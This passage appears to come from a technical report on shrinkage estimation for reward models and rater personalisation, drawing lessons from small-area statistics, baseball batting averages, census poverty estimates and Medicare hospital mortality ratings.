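Most of the 8.58% comes from giving each rater their own line, and shrinking those lines removes a further 0.4 points. The test is to predict single ratings, which are noisy, so much of the remaining error would probably be there even if the designer knew every rater's true line.

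The shrunken lines beat the single line only from five ratings per rater. With about three, they did worse, and Raj advises using the single line until a rater has supplied five. Raj attributes the worse results to the trade-off between bias and variance. That cannot be the whole explanation, because with the right centre, τ and V, the formula never does worse on average than ignoring the rater's own ratings. Bad inputs seem a likelier cause, since three points determine a line very poorly, especially if their reward scores are close together.

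Shrinking only the offsets gave a 7.46% improvement, and shrinking only the slopes gave 0.74%. The gain from offsets appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward scores so they carried no information. PEBS therefore mostly learns how generous or strict each rater is.

The result also depends on how Raj split the data. A random split puts ratings from the same conversation into both the fitting data and the test data. The improvement was 7.55% when the test used each rater's latest ratings, and 5.88% when it used whole conversations left out of the fitting data. On the whole-conversation test, a rival method, P-GenRM, achieved 8.13%. P-GenRM sorts users into learned types and fits a line for each type, so borrowing from similar people may work better than borrowing from everyone.

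Estimating τ added little error with 1,394 raters. In simulations based on PRISM, the squared error of the shrunken slopes was on average 0.2% higher than if Raj had known the true τ, and 1.7% higher in the worst of 100 runs. With 100 raters, the average excess was 3.9%, and in the worst run the error nearly doubled. The simulated raters followed the method's assumptions exactly, so these figures do not cover raters who break them.

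Two of Raj's other tests went badly. One used HelpSteer2, a dataset that does not identify its raters, so Raj treated its five quality scales as five raters. With reward models trained to predict coherence, shrinkage cut the error on coherence by 42% for Phi-3 but raised it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. The Llama and Yi models gave nearly the same score to everything, which makes a slope hard to estimate, and five cases are far too few to estimate τ. On PRISM and on a set of harm ratings, PEBS improved all three reward models that Raj tried, including one built on Llama, so the HelpSteer2 failure is a warning about the inputs more than about human raters or Llama.

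The other failure, a wrong forecast of the gain, is more worrying for a designer who plans ahead. The formula implies that shrinkage reduces the average squared error by τ²w compared with giving every case the centre (25 × 0.2 = 5 in the running example), so a small pilot should be enough to forecast the gain. For PRISM, the forecast was 8.43%, close to the 8.58% that Raj observed. For MultiPref, where raters state their preference between two outputs on a five-point scale, the forecast was 17.96% and the actual gain was 0.47%. Raj attributes the gap to the assumption that values are normally distributed, which a five-point scale does not fit. The problem was visible only in ratings kept out of the fit, not in the estimates of τ and σ.

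### A wrong centre

So far the centre has been right. If it is off by d points, the average squared error becomes

w²V + (1 − w)²(τ² + d²)

In the running example, with w still at 0.2, a centre that is 10 points off raises the error from 20 to 84. If the centre is more than about 11 points off, using the four labels alone gives a lower error.

With 200 kinds, an error of this size is easy to find and fix. The average of all 800 labels is accurate to within about a point, so the designer can use it as the centre. Alternatively, the designer can keep the stated centre and measure the spread around it, which raises w to 0.56 and reduces the error to 56. Neither remedy is available for a single new case, so the designer has to set the strength by judging how good the prior is.

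*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) varies a prior's quality and strength together. Its program sends each prompt to one of three language models, using linear regression to predict each model's score on the prompt. The program is a bandit, so it learns only from the reward of the option it picks. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, supplies the scores, so there are no human labels. The program can start from a regression fitted to old prompts, and a setting determines how many observations this prior counts for, as σ²/τ² does above.

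Regret is the total reward lost by not choosing the best model for each prompt. Over 1,824 prompts, the median regret without a prior was 78.2.

| Strength of the prior, in observations | Regret with a representative prior | Regret with an inverted prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.2 (−17%) | 78.2 (no change) |
| 100 | 61.9 (−21%) | 89.9 (+15%) |
| 1,000 | 55.5 (−29%) | 106.9 (+37%) |

For the inverted prior, Taberner-Miller swapped the scores of the best and the worst model. Milder errors did no harm at any strength. A prior fitted only to general-knowledge questions reduced regret to 58.3 at the highest strength. One fitted only to school mathematics problems, which all three models answer about equally well, still kept regret between 60.9 and 66.7. A random sample of 1,680 prompts from the full mixture worked as well as all 8,373, so the old data's similarity to the new data mattered more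 than its quantity.

By these medians, raising the strength from 10 to 1,000 lowers regret by about 10 units if the prior is representative and raises it by about 29 if the prior is inverted. If those are the only two possibilities, the stronger setting lowers expected regret only when the chance of inversion is below about one in four. Several features of the experiment favour strong priors. ParetoBandit gradually forgets old evidence, so only about 5% of the prior's influence is left after 1,000 prompts. The version without a prior also explored more, which accounts for an unknown part of its regret. Finally, choosing a model requires only that the scores rank the models correctly, and the general-knowledge prior preserved that ranking, but other uses of a score also depend on its size.

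Taberner-Miller lists more consistent results as a further benefit. The standard deviation of regret across the 20 runs was 24.8 without a prior and at most 4.9 with any prior, including the inverted ones. For the inverted prior at full strength, however, the low standard deviation only means that the program did badly in every run.

The same work suggests that the designer choose the strength by deciding how many new observations it should take for the evidence to count as much as the prior. Without forgetting, that number is the prior's strength, because w is one half when n equals σ²/τ². The number is easier to discuss than τ, and people who disagree about the prior can still agree on how soon the data should outweigh it.

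### Synthetic labels as a prior

When a language model supplies the prior as made-up labels, the number of labels sets the prior's strength. In *Jump Start or False Start?*, Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained bandits on choices that language models made in the role of survey respondents, then had the bandits continue learning from real people's choices. The real choices came from three American surveys, in which 1,970 people chose between hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines, 1,714 between immigrants to admit, and about 2,100 between holiday destinations.

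To test how much error the method could tolerate, they reversed a random share of the synthetic choices. Where the language model broadly agreed with people, the head start survived up to about 30% reversed choices and disappeared at around 40%. Beyond 50%, the synthetic choices made learning worse than starting without them. Reversing a share p of the choices multiplies their signal by 1 − 2p, which leaves 40% at p = 0.3, 20% at p = 0.4 and none at p = 0.5. Replacing choices with random ones did less damage, as we would expect, because with two options half of the replacements match the original.

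Random reversals weaken a prior, but they don't point it in the wrong direction unless they affect more than half the choices. Systematic disagreement is more dangerous. On tasks where the language model's preferences differed consistently from people's, Bayley and colleagues found that starting from the prior could be worse than starting without one, even with no reversals added. In their analysis, the prior affects regret only through the distance between its coefficients and the true ones, weighted by the amount of synthetic data. Four times as much data with the same error roughly doubles this weighted distance. Since a language model can produce synthetic labels almost for free, a designer who counts each one as a real label could end up with an extremely strong prior without deciding how strong it should be.

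The obvious remedy is to count each synthetic label as only a fraction c of a human one. Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, work out what this does to the bias. With n human labels and m synthetic ones that are all off by b, the bias of the estimate is roughly

b × cm / (n + cm)

Averaging four human labels with 100 synthetic ones that are 10 points too high gives a bias of 9.6 points if each synthetic label counts as much as a human one, 7.1 if it counts a tenth as much, and 2 if it counts a hundredth as much.

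They also tried to set c automatically, by lowering it whenever the language model's recent predictions had been poor. The evidence is thin, since each result comes from a single run of 100 rounds. On news recommendations, regret was 32 without a language model, 26 with c fixed at 0.1, and 33 with the automatic rule. On a task of deciding which mushrooms to eat, where the language model's predictions were erratic, a fixed c of 0.1 raised regret from 265 to 295. The wording of the question mattered more than the rule for c. Asking the language model about abstract rewards instead of clicks on articles raised regret on the news task to 35.

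The automatic rule may have performed poorly partly because it treats noise as error. If a reader has a 20% chance of clicking on an article, even a correct prediction of 20% has an average squared error of 0.16. With the settings that Pershin and colleagues used, that error alone would eventually cut c from 0.3 to about 0.06.

### Weakening the prior as evidence grows

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, build the prior into the training of the reward model. Their model takes some example preferences along with each new pair of outputs and adjusts its prediction based on the examples. During training, a penalty with weight λ/N pulls the predicted probabilities towards 50%. Here λ is a constant and N is the number of examples, so the pull weakens as the number of examples grows.

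For a single training pair, they prove that the best predicted probability for the chosen output is

(1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

With λ = 0.1, this is 92% for one example and 98% for four, or Bradley-Terry leads of 2.4 and 3.7 points. Without the penalty, the best lead would be infinite, as it was for the three unanimous raters. The proof treats each pair separately, but a real network has to fit all its pairs with the same parameters, so actual leads will differ.

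To test the effect of the penalty, Hong and colleagues reversed some of the examples and measured how closely the model's choices followed the mixture. If 30% of the examples are reversed, the model should follow the reversed preference 30% of the time. The table gives the average gap between these two percentages on a dataset of safety preferences.

| Examples | No penalty | Fixed penalty | Declining penalty |
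|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The declining penalty is weaker than the fixed one at all three sizes. It did worse than the fixed penalty with four examples and better with 32, which fits the shrinkage formula, where the prior's share falls as labels accumulate. However, the schedule λ/N was chosen rather than estimated from how much preferences vary. This prior is safer than most of the others in one respect. Because it is centred on 50%, it makes the model understate preferences but does not favour any group's taste.

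## Finding the cases that lose accuracy: lessons from small-area statistics

A well-chosen w gives the lowest average error over all cases, but the estimates for some cases are still less accurate than they would be using only those cases' own labels. Government statisticians have faced this problem since the 1970s, when they began to estimate incomes for places with few survey respondents by pulling each place's survey result towards a prediction. A complete count later gave the true figure for some of these places, which shows whether the adjustment made each estimate more or less accurate.

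### The break-even distance

Take a case whose true value is d points from the centre. Over many redraws of its labels, the shrunken estimate has an average squared error of

w²V + (1 − w)²d²

The case's own labels alone have an average squared error of V. Shrinkage therefore helps if (1 − w)²d² is smaller than (1 − w²)V, which is the same as

d² < V(1 + w) / (1 − w)

With the best weight, w = τ²/(τ² + V), the right-hand side simplifies, and shrinkage helps a case only if

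d² < 2τ² + V

For the 200 kinds of reply with four labels each, τ² is 25 and V is 100, so the break-even distance is √150, or about 12.2 points. If a kind of reply is 15 points from the centre, its estimate is on average only 3 points from the centre, and its expected squared error rises from 100 to 148, of which 144 comes from bias.

The next table assumes that the true values are normally distributed.

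| Labels per kind | Break-even distance | Kinds beyond it, out of 200 | Error for a kind 15 points out, with the prior | Without the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.2 | 3 | 148 | 100 |
| 16 | 8.7 | 17 | 62.5 | 25 |
| 64 | 7.5 | 27 | 13 | 6.25 |

Buying more labels makes more kinds of cases lose accuracy from blending, because their own labels become good enough to beat the blend even when the prior's error is smaller. But the losses become small, so the number of losing cases means little without the size of their losses.

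Luck also complicates the count. In any single dataset with four labels per kind, shrinkage moves the estimate away from the truth for about a quarter of the kinds, even if the centre and τ are exactly right. Most of these are ordinary kinds whose four labels happened to average close to the true value, so shrinkage pulled the estimate away from it. Only 1.4% of the kinds would lose accuracy on average over many redraws of the labels.

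The labels are a poor guide to which kinds those are. Label averages scatter around the centre with a standard deviation of 11.2 points. If the designer flagged every kind whose average is more than two standard deviations from the centre, they would catch a kind that is truly 15 points away only about 23% of the time. They would flag about nine of the 200 kinds, and on average fewer than one of them would truly lie beyond the break-even distance.

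### Eighteen baseball players

The best-known test of shrinkage on individual cases is in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975). Efron and Morris used the batting averages of 18 major-league players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. A batting average is the share of a player's at-bats, or official attempts, that end in a hit. They treated each player's average over his remaining at-bats, which numbered between 70 and 586, as the true value.

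Efron and Morris transformed the averages so that each had a sampling variance of about 1. They then used the spread between players to estimate τ² as 0.264, which gave a w of 0.209 and moved every estimate 79% of the way to the centre. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and 15 of the 18 estimates improved.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of the season |
|---|---|---|---|
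| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Swoboda | .244 | .259 | .230 |
| Rodriguez | .222 | .254 | .226 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

Efron and Morris deliberately included Roberto Clemente as an extreme case that should be hard for the method. He was known from earlier seasons as an exceptional hitter, so he was not exchangeable with the other players. Shrinkage pulled his average down to .290, and he went on to hit .346.

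Shrinkage made Clemente's estimate only slightly worse, though he has become the standard example of the harm it does. His early average was 54 thousandths too high, and the shrunken estimate was 56 thousandths too low. This is consistent with the break-even rule, since his later average was about 1.2 from the centre on the transformed scale, where the break-even distance is √(2 × 0.264 + 1), or 1.24. Shrinkage mainly changed the kind of error. His own average could have been off in either direction, but a method that moves everyone 79% of the way to the centre will underrate hitters like Clemente in most seasons.

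The other two players who lost accuracy, Swoboda and Rodriguez, were weak hitters whose early averages happened to be nearly right. Thurman Munson had the largest error with or without shrinkage, and shrinkage roughly halved it. If the method's assumptions held exactly, we would expect four or five of the 18 players to lose accuracy by chance, so three is not surprising.

A single case can lose much more accuracy than Clemente's did. Efron and Morris calculate that with 18 players, the expected squared error for one of them can reach 4.6 times that of the player's own average. This happens when one player is very different and the others are nearly identical, which makes the estimated spread small. The maximum ratio is roughly a quarter of the number of cases, so adding more ordinary cases to the pool raises it.

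Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, trace the problem to the usual combination of a normal prior and squared error, which moves every case the same proportion of the way to the centre. Assuming a larger spread would help Clemente, but it would also reduce the shrinkage for ordinary players, whose estimates benefit from it. A prior that gives extreme values more probability moves distant cases a smaller proportion of the way, as do caps on shrinkage. With one such prior, Clemente's estimate rose to .314 and the total squared error fell by 5%, a small gain on 18 players whose results were known in advance.

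Their comparison of ways to choose between priors is more relevant to finding misjudged cases. Two standard measures of predictive fit, WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation, slightly favoured the normal priors, although the differences were small compared with their standard errors. But the normal priors' 80% prediction intervals for Clemente did not include .346, while those from three of the heavier-tailed models did. One player's result cannot establish which intervals are better in general, but it illustrates how a measure averaged over 18 players can favour a model that fails on the most unusual one.

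### Incomes in small towns

In 1979 the statisticians Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published a method that gives each place its own centre, rather than one centre shared by all, as with the baseball players. They needed the average income per person in American places with fewer than 1,000 residents, but the 1970 census had asked only a 20% sample of people about income. Rao and Molina explain in *Small Area Estimation Methods, Applications and Practical Demonstration* that the standard error for a place of 100 people was about 30% of its average income per person.

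The Fay-Herriot model has two parts:

- true value = prediction from a regression + the place's own deviation, with variance τ²
- survey estimate = true value + sampling error, with a known variance V for that place

The final estimate gives the survey result the usual weight w and the regression prediction the rest. This no longer requires assuming that places are exchangeable in their incomes, only that they are exchangeable in how far their incomes differ from the predictions. A reward-model designer could do the same for raters by predicting each rater's strictness from profession or language and then shrinking the rater's estimated strictness towards that prediction.

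Better predictors reduce τ². Fay and Herriot worked with the logarithm of income, and in North Dakota the estimated τ² fell from 0.072 with county income as the only predictor to 0.004 when they added housing values and tax records. For a place of 200 people, V is 0.045, so the survey's weight falls from 0.62 to 0.08. In Iowa and Nebraska the estimated τ² was zero, which would give the survey no weight. A good regression therefore improves estimates on average, but when it is wrong about a particular place, that place's survey data do little to correct the error. Fay and Herriot limited this problem by capping how far the regression could pull an estimate from the survey value.

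In 1973 the government took complete censuses of a random sample of places, which allowed a direct check. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the counted income.

| Population | Places checked | Survey alone | Shrunken estimate | County average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 17 | 28.6% | 22.0% | 31.6% |
| 500 to 999 | 7 | 19.1% | 15.6% | 19.3% |

The combined estimates were better on average than either estimate alone, and the Census Bureau adopted them for sharing federal revenue with local governments. But in the individual results listed by Rao and Molina, the error was larger after shrinkage in nine of the 24 places.

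In three of those nine places, the survey happened to be within 5% of the truth, and shrinkage raised the error to between 8% and 10%. This was bad luck, and the estimates were still good. In two others, the county average was off by 95% and 100%, and shrinkage raised the error from 48% to 55% in one and from 61% to 79% in the other. Those averages were almost certainly too high, since an average that was 100% too low would mean an income of zero. These were probably poor places in much richer counties, and shrinkage made them look less poor.

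The size of these errors is uncertain because the 1973 censuses left missing incomes blank, while the 1970 census had filled them in. The counted incomes are therefore too low, which probably explains why the shrunken estimates were consistently higher than the counts. The bias also affects the survey estimates, so it cannot by itself explain why shrinkage made the estimates for two places worse.

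### Child poverty and school funding

The US Census Bureau's Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates (SAIPE) programme uses the same model to estimate the number of poor children aged 5 to 17 in each county and school district. Rao and Molina report that these estimates guided the allocation of more than $7 billion to counties for 1997–98, which states then divided among school districts.

To estimate poverty in a county, the Census Bureau starts with the county's own result from the American Community Survey. It also predicts the county's figure by regression, using predictors that include tax returns, food-assistance records, population estimates and the last census. According to its *2010 – 2024 County-Level Estimation Details*, the Bureau then combines the survey result and the prediction using empirical Bayes, weighting each by its relative precision.

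*Use of ACS Data to Produce SAIPE Model-Based Estimates of Poverty* notes that school districts have too little data for this kind of model. The Census Bureau instead builds a synthetic estimate for each district from the county's figure, tax data and five years of survey results. The estimates are therefore weakest for school districts, which are the final recipients of the money.

A National Research Council panel that reviewed the programme favoured the weighted average because it balances errors in the regression against sampling error in the survey. Rao and Molina, drawing on the panel's work, compare county estimates for 1990 with that year's census. SAIPE's average error was 16.4%, against 26.1% and 26.2% for two methods that carried forward patterns from the 1980 census. This strongly supports using shrinkage over ten-year-old data. However, the comparison did not include estimates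 from the survey alone, and an average over counties cannot show which counties have large errors.

One weakness arose before any shrinkage. The regression predicts the logarithm of the number of poor children, and zero has no logarithm, so the county model discarded every sampled county in which the survey found no poor children (Slud, 2003).

Suppose 10% of children are poor in each of many small counties, and a survey samples ten children in each. About 35% of the counties will have no poor child in the sample. The average poverty rate measured in the remaining counties will be about 15%, because it leaves out the zeros. A designer who models the logarithm of a failure rate and drops topics on which raters recorded no failures would introduce the same bias. Shrinkage would then pull every topic towards a centre that is too high.

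### Why shrunken estimates look too alike

Even when every single estimate is the best available, the collection of estimates gives a false picture of how much the cases differ. The label averages have a variance of τ² + V. Shrinkage multiplies their distances from the centre by w, so the variance of the shrunken estimates is

w²(τ² + V) = wτ²

This is always smaller than the true variance, τ². In the running example, the true values have a standard deviation of 5 points, while the shrunken estimates have a standard deviation of only 2.2. The baseball estimates ranged from .239 to .290, while the players' later averages ranged from .200 to .346. Some of that wider range is due to luck, especially for Alvis, who batted only 70 more times.

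The difference matters whenever someone counts the cases beyond a threshold, such as the districts that qualify for extra money or the topics on which a reward model scores replies far too high. The table shows the number of kinds of reply that are more than 10 points above the centre.

| | Standard deviation | Kinds more than 10 points above the centre, out of 200 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
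| True values | 5 | 5 | – |
| Label averages | 11.2 | 37 | 100 |
| Shrunken estimates | 2.2 | 0 | 20 |
| Constrained estimates | 5 | 5 | 27.6 |

Constrained estimates, the last row, solve the counting problem by shrinking less. They multiply each distance from the centre by √w instead of w, which makes their variance equal to τ². This raises the average squared error from 20 to 27.6, slightly more than the error from giving every kind the same score. But the estimates are more accurate for kinds far from the centre. For a kind of reply 15 points away, the squared error is 89, compared with 148 after ordinary shrinkage and 100 with the labels alone.

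With four labels per kind of reply, the designer can learn from constrained estimates how many kinds are extreme without learning which ones. The estimates put about five kinds above the threshold, which is the correct number, but on average fewer than one of those five truly belongs there.

When cases have different amounts of data, shrinkage can change their order. Efron and Morris also analysed blood tests for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, from 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. One city's infection rate was 29% above what its age mix predicted, the largest excess of any city, but the standard error was 30 percentage points. Shrinkage cut the excess to 3.5%, and the city fell from first place to twelfth. Another city's rate was 21% above the prediction with a standard error of only 4 points, and shrinkage reduced that excess only to 19%.

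Ranking by shrunken estimates mixes up how high a city's rate probably is with how much data the city has. "Triple-goal" estimates, which Wei Shen and Thomas Louis introduced in 1998, deal with ranks separately. They aim to give good individual values, good ranks and a realistic spread at once:

1. Estimate the distribution of the true values across all cases.
2. Work out each case's expected rank, allowing for the uncertainty in every estimate.
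3. Give the case with the highest expected rank the highest value in the estimated distribution, the next case the next value, and so on.

If all cases have equally precise data and the values are normally distributed, the triple-goal estimates are close to the constrained estimates. For a single case, both are less accurate on average than the ordinary shrunken estimate. A designer might reasonably use shrunken estimates to score outputs and triple-goal estimates to report how many groups of raters differ sharply from the average.

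### Matching a reliable total

Statistical agencies usually adjust small-area estimates to agree with a more reliable figure for a larger area, a step they call benchmarking. According to the Census Bureau's *SAIPE Methodology*, district estimates add up to the county estimate, county estimates to the state estimate, and state estimates to the national estimate. The simplest way to benchmark is to multiply all the estimates within a larger area by the same factor.

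Suppose a county has three school districts with 100, 100 and 400 poor children, and shrinkage gives estimates of 160, 160 and 250. These add up to 570, but the county's reliable total is 600, so the agency multiplies each estimate by 600/570.

| District | True number | Shrunken estimate | After benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 160 | 168 |
| B | 100 | 160 | 168 |
| C | 400 | 250 | 263 |
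| Total | 600 | 570 | 600 |

The total is now right, but the estimate for district C is still 137 children too low. The estimates for districts A and B, which were already too high, have each risen by eight. If the first estimates had added up to 600, benchmarking would have changed nothing, however wrong each one was. Benchmarking multiplies every estimate by the same factor, which leaves the ratios between districts unchanged, and the total alone doesn't show how the children are divided among the districts.

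Benchmarking helps correct an error that all areas share, such as a regression that predicts too little poverty everywhere. Matching several sets of totals can correct more than this shared error. Rao and Molina describe Canadian estimates of how many people the 1991 census missed in 96 groups defined by province, age and sex. Statisticians scaled these estimates to agree with direct estimates for each province and for each age and sex group, which tended to move the shrunken figures back towards the groups' own data. But each extra total must itself be reliable, which requires more data.

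The equivalent for a reward model would be to shift all its scores equally until their average over all topics matches the average human rating. This would remove a general tendency to overrate, but it would leave the scores for medical refusals and greetings as far apart as before. It would also do little for policy training, where a constant added to every score cancels out.

### Raters with few labels

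The prior pulls hardest on raters with few labels. For a very strict PRISM rater with a true offset of 30 points below the average, applying the formula to the figures Raj reports gives the following results.

| Ratings from this rater | Average estimate of the offset | Squared error with shrinkage | Without shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17 points below average | 205 | 92 |
| 144 | 29 points below average | 4.5 | 3.8 |

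Shrinkage more than doubles the strict rater's error with six ratings but hardly changes it with 144. Yet strong shrinkage is not harmful in itself. The break-even distance is about 18 points with six ratings and 15 with 144, so a rater with few ratings has to be more unusual before shrinkage does harm. Raters with few ratings who are otherwise like everyone else gain the most from it.

The danger is that raters with few ratings may differ from everyone else. Raj notes that they may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups. The centre would then mostly reflect other people, and these raters' estimates would be pulled towards it most strongly because they have the least data.

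Demographic records may not be enough to find the people affected. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English explained how raters differed in slope and offset. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and gender explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets. An audit that checks average errors by demographic group could therefore miss most of the unusually strict or generous raters in PRISM.

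Raj counts the raters who gain from shrinkage against one baseline and those who lose against another. Shrinkage predicted a rater's unseen ratings better than that rater's own unshrunken line for 77.3% of the 1,394 raters. It predicted them worse than the single line fitted to everyone for 392 raters (28.1%), whom Raj counts as "hurt".

The difference matters because the two baselines pick out opposite kinds of people. Compared with giving every case the centre, shrinkage loses on average only for cases very near it, where

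d² < τ²V / (τ² + 2V)

In the running example, this means kinds of reply within 3.3 points of the centre. For these, the centre is so close that blending in four noisy labels makes the estimate worse. Between 3.3 and 12.2 points, the blend is more accurate than either the centre or the labels alone. Beyond 12.2 points, the labels alone are most accurate.

The 392 people are probably in large part typical raters whose few ratings were misleading. Raj instead presents the 28.1% as the usual weakness of shrinkage, that it is wrong for the rare rater who is truly extreme. The baseline does not support that reading, because a truly extreme rater generally does better with a partly personal correction than with none. Another of Raj's results also suggests that unusual raters benefit. On pairs of outputs, personal corrections improved the average Bradley-Terry loss by 5.7% compared with the single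 line, but the typical pair hardly changed. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. Unusual slopes seem a better explanation, because an offset cancels when the same rater compares two outputs, but in either case the gain went to unusual raters.

An audit of raters whom the prior has pulled too far should therefore start by comparing shrinkage with their own lines. Shrinkage did no better than these lines for 22.7% of raters, or about 316 people. Many of them were probably just lucky with their own ratings, like Swoboda and Rodriguez. Refitting both corrections to new ratings from the same people would help separate lucky raters from truly unusual ones, since the lucky ones should mostly stop losing accuracy from shrinkage, while the unusual ones should tend to keep losing it.

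## Judging individual hospitals by shrunken scores

An overseer who wants to find badly scored topics or misjudged raters may have only the shrunken estimates. American patients likewise had only shrunken estimates when Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people, published a mortality rate for each hospital on the Hospital Compare website. For heart attacks, the rate was meant to show the share of patients who died within 30 days, adjusted for how ill they were on arrival.

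### How Medicare's model rated a hospital

George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, describe a calculation with three steps:

1. Predict each patient's log-odds of dying, ln(p / (1 − p)), from the patient's age and illnesses plus an effect for the hospital.
2. Assume that all hospital effects come from one normal distribution, and shrink each effect towards that distribution's mean.
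3. Divide the hospital's predicted mortality by the mortality expected if a typical hospital had treated the same patients, then multiply by the national rate.

Suppose the national rate is 15%, true rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a hospital with patients of average risk has a true mortality of 25%. If it treats ten patients, the variance of its observed rate due to chance is about 0.15 × 0.85 / 10 = 0.01275, which is a standard deviation of 11 points. The own-data weight is 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.01275), or about 0.03, so the hospital's expected reported rate is 15.3%. The table repeats this calculation for larger hospitals. These calculations use percentages directly, so Medicare's model, which uses log-odds, would give slightly different figures.

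| Patients | Own-data weight | Expected report if true mortality is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 15.3% |
| 79 | 0.20 | 17.0% |
| 319 | 0.50 | 20.0% |
| 2,782 | 0.90 | 24.0% |

George and colleagues analysed two and a half years of Medicare records, in which the median number of heart-attack patients per hospital was 79 and the largest was 2,782. Small numbers are a lasting problem. *Twenty-Year Trends in Outcomes for Older Adults With Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports a median of 31 patients per hospital a year in both 1995 and 2014.

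Ten patients can hardly change the reported mortality, which would be 14.5% if they all survived and 17.6% if they all died. The model's 95% interval around 15.3% would not reveal the error either, because it runs from about 11% to 19% and excludes the true rate. The interval assumes that the hospital belongs to the same distribution as the others, where a mortality of 25% is five standard deviations from the mean and practically impossible.

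Hospital Compare described most hospitals as no different from the national average. For a large hospital, this description was based on data from its patients, but for a very small one it mostly reflected the model's assumption that the hospital was close to average.

### Checking small hospitals as a group

Ten patients are too few to test the assumption for one hospital, but pooling patients from several hundred small hospitals makes it possible to test it for small hospitals in general. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) did this in *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, using Medicare claims for 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. They compared the average mortality rates from Medicare's model with the observed rates, then refitted the model with each hospital's volume, the number of heart-attack patients it treats, as a predictor.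 Medicare's model underestimated mortality at low-volume hospitals, and adding volume improved the predictions.

George's group, which included Silber and Rosenbaum, repeated the check on new patients, fitting several models to two years of records and testing them on the following six months. They tested the models on the fifth of hospitals that had treated the fewest heart-attack patients, at most 23 in three years. These 747 hospitals had 1,302 patients in the test period, an average of fewer than two each.

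Those patients were also older and sicker than patients elsewhere. Their average age was 84, compared with 78 at the highest-volume fifth of hospitals. The researchers therefore matched each of them to five patients from high-volume hospitals who had similar ages, illnesses and predicted risk.

| | Low-volume hospitals | Similar patients at high-volume hospitals | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
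| Observed mortality | 28.3% | 19.8% | 8.5 |
| Medicare's model | 23.1% | 21.6% | 1.5 |
| Centre depends on volume | 28.4% | 20.7% | 7.7 |
| Centre depends on volume, staffing and heart procedures | 29.6% | 21.0% | 8.6 |

Medicare's model predicted about 301 deaths at the low-volume hospitals, and 369 patients died. The gap is about four times the standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The model predicted a death rate above the national average for these patients, but it attributed almost all of the excess to their age and illnesses. Its third step removed that part of the excess, so the hospitals looked ordinary.

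The simplest repair still shrinks each hospital's estimate towards a centre, but lets that centre change with the logarithm of the hospital's volume. The fitted slope implies that a patient with a 15% risk of dying at a hospital that treats 1,000 heart attacks in three years would have a risk of about 22% at one that treats ten. A small hospital's estimate still depends mostly on the centre, but the centre now comes from hospitals of similar size.

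The last model in the table also lets the effect of volume vary with the patient's age. It predicted the test data best overall, but the simpler volume model was the most accurate for the low-volume hospitals. The two models differ by about one standard error on those hospitals, so this comparison gives little reason to prefer either.

The same check would work for a reward model. A designer could group topics by how many labels they have and compare each group's average score with the average of new human ratings for that group. If scores are too high wherever labels are scarce, the centre is wrong for those topics, even if no single topic has enough ratings to show it.

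### Reporting the corrected estimate

Improving the centre does not help much if the published figure hides the improvement. Medicare's third step compares each hospital with a typical hospital, and most hospitals are small, even though most patients go to large ones.

In a hypothetical country, 80 small hospitals treat ten patients each, with a mortality of 20%, and 20 large hospitals treat 500 each, with a mortality of 14%. All the patients are equally ill. The national rate per patient is 14.44%, but the average of the hospitals' rates is 18.8%. A small hospital's published rate would therefore be 20/18.8 × 14.44%, or 15.4%, even though the model correctly estimates its mortality at 20%.

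George and colleagues recommend direct standardisation, which predicts what mortality would be if every patient in the country went to a given hospital. In this example it gives 20% for small hospitals and 14% for large ones. A reward-model team that reports scores relative to "the average topic" should likewise check whether it is averaging over topics or over the prompts users send.

### The defence of shrinkage

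Medicare commissioned *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), a review of its method by a committee representing five North American statistical societies. The committee defends shrinkage with the example of a hospital that admits two heart-attack patients. The hospital's observed mortality can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, but the committee considers a true rate outside 5% to 25% extremely unlikely, so publishing any of the three figures would be a mistake.

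Judging hospitals by unshrunken rates would also wrongly flag many ordinary ones. A ten-patient hospital with a true mortality of 15% has an 18% chance of losing three or more patients. Suppose 1,000 hospitals treat ten patients each, and 20 of them have a true mortality of 25% while the rest are at 15%. An overseer who flags every hospital with an observed rate of 30% or more should expect to flag about 186, of which only nine or ten would be bad hospitals. If the overseer used shrunken rates instead, nearly all of the false alarms would disappear, because almost no hospitals would be flagged.

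Ash and colleagues cite unpublished work by Wolfe and Kalbfleisch, who compared the basic shrinkage model with one that estimates every hospital separately. Shrinkage had the lower average error, but it had a larger error for hospitals that really are exceptional and was worse at detecting them. The committee still preferred shrinkage, because separate estimates are so unstable for small hospitals, but wanted Medicare to add hospital characteristics to the model.

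This defence addresses the argument for no shrinkage, but it does not show that the national average is the right value to shrink scores toward. The committee made it a top priority to evaluate using values based on hospital characteristics.

### Whether volume belongs in the model

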